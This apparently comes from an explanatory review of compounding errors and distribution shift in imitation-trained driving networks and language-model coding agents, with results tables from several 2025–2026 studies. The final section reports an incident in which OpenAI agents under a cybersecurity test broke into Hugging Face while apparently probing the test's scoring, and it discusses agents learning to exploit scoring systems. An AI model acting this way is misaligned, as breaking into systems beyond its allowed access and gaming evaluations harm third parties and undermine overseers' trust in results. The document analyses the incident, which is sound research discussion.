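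The sample is only eight systems, and their NAVSIM and closed-loop rankings still differ. SafeDrive, the best of the eight at avoiding collisions, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its closed-loop result to excessive caution, because that test penalises slow driving. Across the eight systems, closed-loop results correlated more strongly with progress (0.83) than with collision avoidance (0.45). All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so they differed little on that measure.

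Compounding error is only one reason for the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop tests often penalise valid alternatives to the human's choice and typically leave out other road users' reactions. It also notes that closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points to plans that are close to the human's path but hard for the controller to follow. Adjusting the planned points to make them physically plausible improved closed-loop driving enough to win a competition.

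Open-loop tests still have some value. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which used a more varied set of scenes, the network with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed-loop tests, and two networks did well on both kinds of test. But *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an open-source driver-assistance model, finds that near-human scores on open-loop benchmarks only weakly reflect closed-loop driving.

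### Training on the car's own drift

If the network's own mistakes take it to unfamiliar states, practice in those states should help. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, tested this with networks that predict a car's path over the next six seconds. They trained two versions of each network with the same architecture and schedule. One learned only from recorded positions, and the other also learned from positions that its own predictions led to:

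1. The network predicts a path from a recorded position.
2. The simulation moves the car along the first two seconds of that path.
3. The network predicts again from where the car ends up, and the process repeats.
4. The loss compares every prediction with where the human driver actually went.

Both versions use supervised learning, so this experiment changes the states but not the training signal. The table shows how often, in percent, the car collided or left the road.

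| Dataset | New prediction every | Collisions: recorded states only | Collisions: own states added | Off-road: recorded states only | Off-road: own states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 6 s | 2.97 | 2.96 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| nuScenes | 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.08 | 5.65 | 1.86 |
| DeepScenario | 6 s | 2.23 | 1.90 | 7.26 | 6.03 |
| DeepScenario | 0.5 s | 4.46 | 2.92 | 22.28 | 8.62 |
| Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 1.64 | 1.69 | 11.76 | 11.99 |
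| Argoverse 2 | 0.5 s | 2.84 | 2.35 | 16.67 | 15.07 |

The two versions did about equally well when they made one prediction for the whole six seconds. When they made a new prediction every half second, the version trained on its own states had 17% to 35% fewer collisions. On nuScenes, the collision rates were the same for the first 1.5 seconds and then diverged, as one would expect if small errors were accumulating. The main limitation is that the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react.

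If the loss from a later prediction can also change the earlier prediction that moved the car, the network may learn to reach places from which prediction is easy rather than to recover. Networks trained that way had the fewest collisions when the interval between predictions matched the one used in training, and did worse at other intervals. Preventing the later loss from changing the earlier prediction made them work better at shorter intervals.

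Training a network on states it reaches itself also helps complete driving systems. *OPTED* (2026) fine-tuned two driving networks on their own simulated drives, with a teacher providing the targets. Their scores in a closed-loop challenge rose from 26.5 to 41.8 and from 3.9 to 37.1, which was better than behaviour cloning with the same training budget. The driving was still poor. In another evaluation, the first network averaged 210 metres between infractions, up from 140. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which adapts DAgger to driving, reports its strongest results on long routes and in out-of-distribution tests.

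Other teams use RL. *AXE* (2026) describes a network that first imitates recorded drives and then trains with PPO in a simulator built from real scenes, where a collision or leaving the road ends the episode. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score 10.29% higher than the previous RL method's. The carmaker Xiaomi reports in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) that closed-loop RL substantially improved its collision rate compared with other systems. These comparisons do not show whether the improvements came from the reward or from closed-loop practice.

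Two other results suggest that the practice matters more than the reward. The networks in *Rectify, Don't Regret* improved without any reward. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that closed-loop studies have found that RL on open-loop objectives can make a car trade safety margin for progress. The systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reward does not seem to be enough if training never exposes the car to the consequences of its actions.

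Closed-loop training also depends on realistic traffic, and the simulated road users are often learned models with the same weakness. In *Flow-ERD*, Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) explain that these models train on recorded histories but must then predict from their own output. In their simulator, an eight-second scene takes 16 rounds of prediction. The usual remedies pull the simulated traffic back towards the recordings, which may make it less varied. A car that trains in such traffic could meet too few unusual drivers.

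### Software agents that lose their way

A language-model agent that fixes bugs reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes for up to 80 turns. Its input at each turn includes everything it has done so far. If it settles on the wrong file early, the mistake stays in its history and affects later decisions.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far language-model agents drift from the expert they imitate. The students were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on successful work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each student and the expert 50 times on each of ten bugs. They used another model to convert the history at each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, then calculated the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's.

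The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising more slowly after that. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close together, so ordinary variation does not explain the growth. But a history contains all the earlier turns, so one early difference remains in every later measurement. A student may also succeed by a different route. The result shows that students end up with histories their training did not cover, but it doesn't show that they make more mistakes per turn.

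As a remedy, Lauffer and colleagues had the expert take over partway through the student's runs:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and finishes the job.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final code passes its tests and the run contains no long repetitive stretches.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns as context.

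In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it. Here the expert continues to the end, so the tests can check the result, whereas DAgger would ask the expert for a single action in each state.

The table shows how many tasks the 32-billion-parameter student resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after training on different mixtures of runs. (The 34.4% follows from a reported difference of 23 tasks.)

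| Additional training | Number of runs | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2% |
| Expert runs only | 2,000 | 34.4% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 1,922 | 39.0% |
| Expert runs only | 3,000 | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 2,961 | 40.0% |

With about the same number of runs, corrections added 4 to 5 percentage points. If the test results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 3 points. Using the same tasks for every model probably reduces this error, and the gain appeared at both model sizes, but the evidence is moderate. Corrections also raised the smaller student's score from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, another set of problems from the same benchmark.

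Training the students on their own successful runs brought the smaller one little or no benefit and severely reduced the larger one's performance. When the larger student trained on its own turns as well as the expert's in the corrected runs, it resolved only 31.8% of tasks, and almost all the gain disappeared. So the students benefited from seeing their own states paired with the expert's actions. Training on a student's own successes only teaches it to imitate runs that passed the tests and never makes failed behaviour less likely, though Lauffer and colleagues treat it as comparable to RL.

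Some runs pass the tests even though they contain long loops, such as reading the same file repeatedly. These runs made up only 3.6% of the larger student's training runs, but leaving them in reduced the resolve rate from 40.0% to 36.4%. Loops remained a common cause of failure after training. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failed runs. Among those in which the agent never submitted a solution, GPT-5 attributed 58% to loops before the additional training and 54% after the best version of it. The maze agents that kept walking into the same wall failed in a similar way.

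### Mistakes that stay in the context

An agent's mistakes may also make later mistakes more likely by serving as examples. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave language models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, so that neither planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure. They planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The next answers became less accurate as the number of errors in the record increased. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

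This differs from the quotation labeller in the earlier example, which had the same 1% chance of a new mistake at every step. Suppose the chance is 1% until the first mistake and 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps, the expected number of new mistakes is then about 4.3, compared with 1 for the labeller. An average error rate measured only on histories without mistakes would not reveal this difference, because it would be 1% in both cases.

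The result for reasoning models suggests that the effect isn't inevitable, but keeping a running total is much simpler than repairing software. A reasoning agent can ignore a wrong total and recalculate it, but if it deletes a file during a repair, it has to deal with the missing file.

### What incidents can and cannot show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a report published that August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's technical report shows that RL training or distribution shift was the cause. The behaviour could reflect goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that had learned during training to exploit scoring systems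 might do the same in familiar conditions.

An incident like this proves that a failure can happen outside a toy environment, and investigators can use the logs to trace how it unfolded. Finding the cause is harder because real systems rarely learn in just one way. Even the driving network in *AXE* combines imitation with RL, and language-model agents usually go through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning before any RL. Developers don't normally train a second copy without one of these stages and give it the same job for comparison. Yadav and colleagues could separate the effect of the model's own states only because their experiments kept the architecture, the schedule and the kind of training signal the same.

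Public reports also give no reliable failure rate. Developers have reasons to publicise their successes, and outsiders are more likely to hear about a failure that damages someone else's system than about one that a developer contains. Failure counts can also mislead when the number of tasks is unknown. Suppose the public learns of ten serious failures by agents trained with RL, which completed 100 million tasks, and two by agents trained only on demonstrations, which completed 1 million. The RL-trained agents had more failures, but their failure rate was 0.1 per million tasks, compared with 2 per million for the others.
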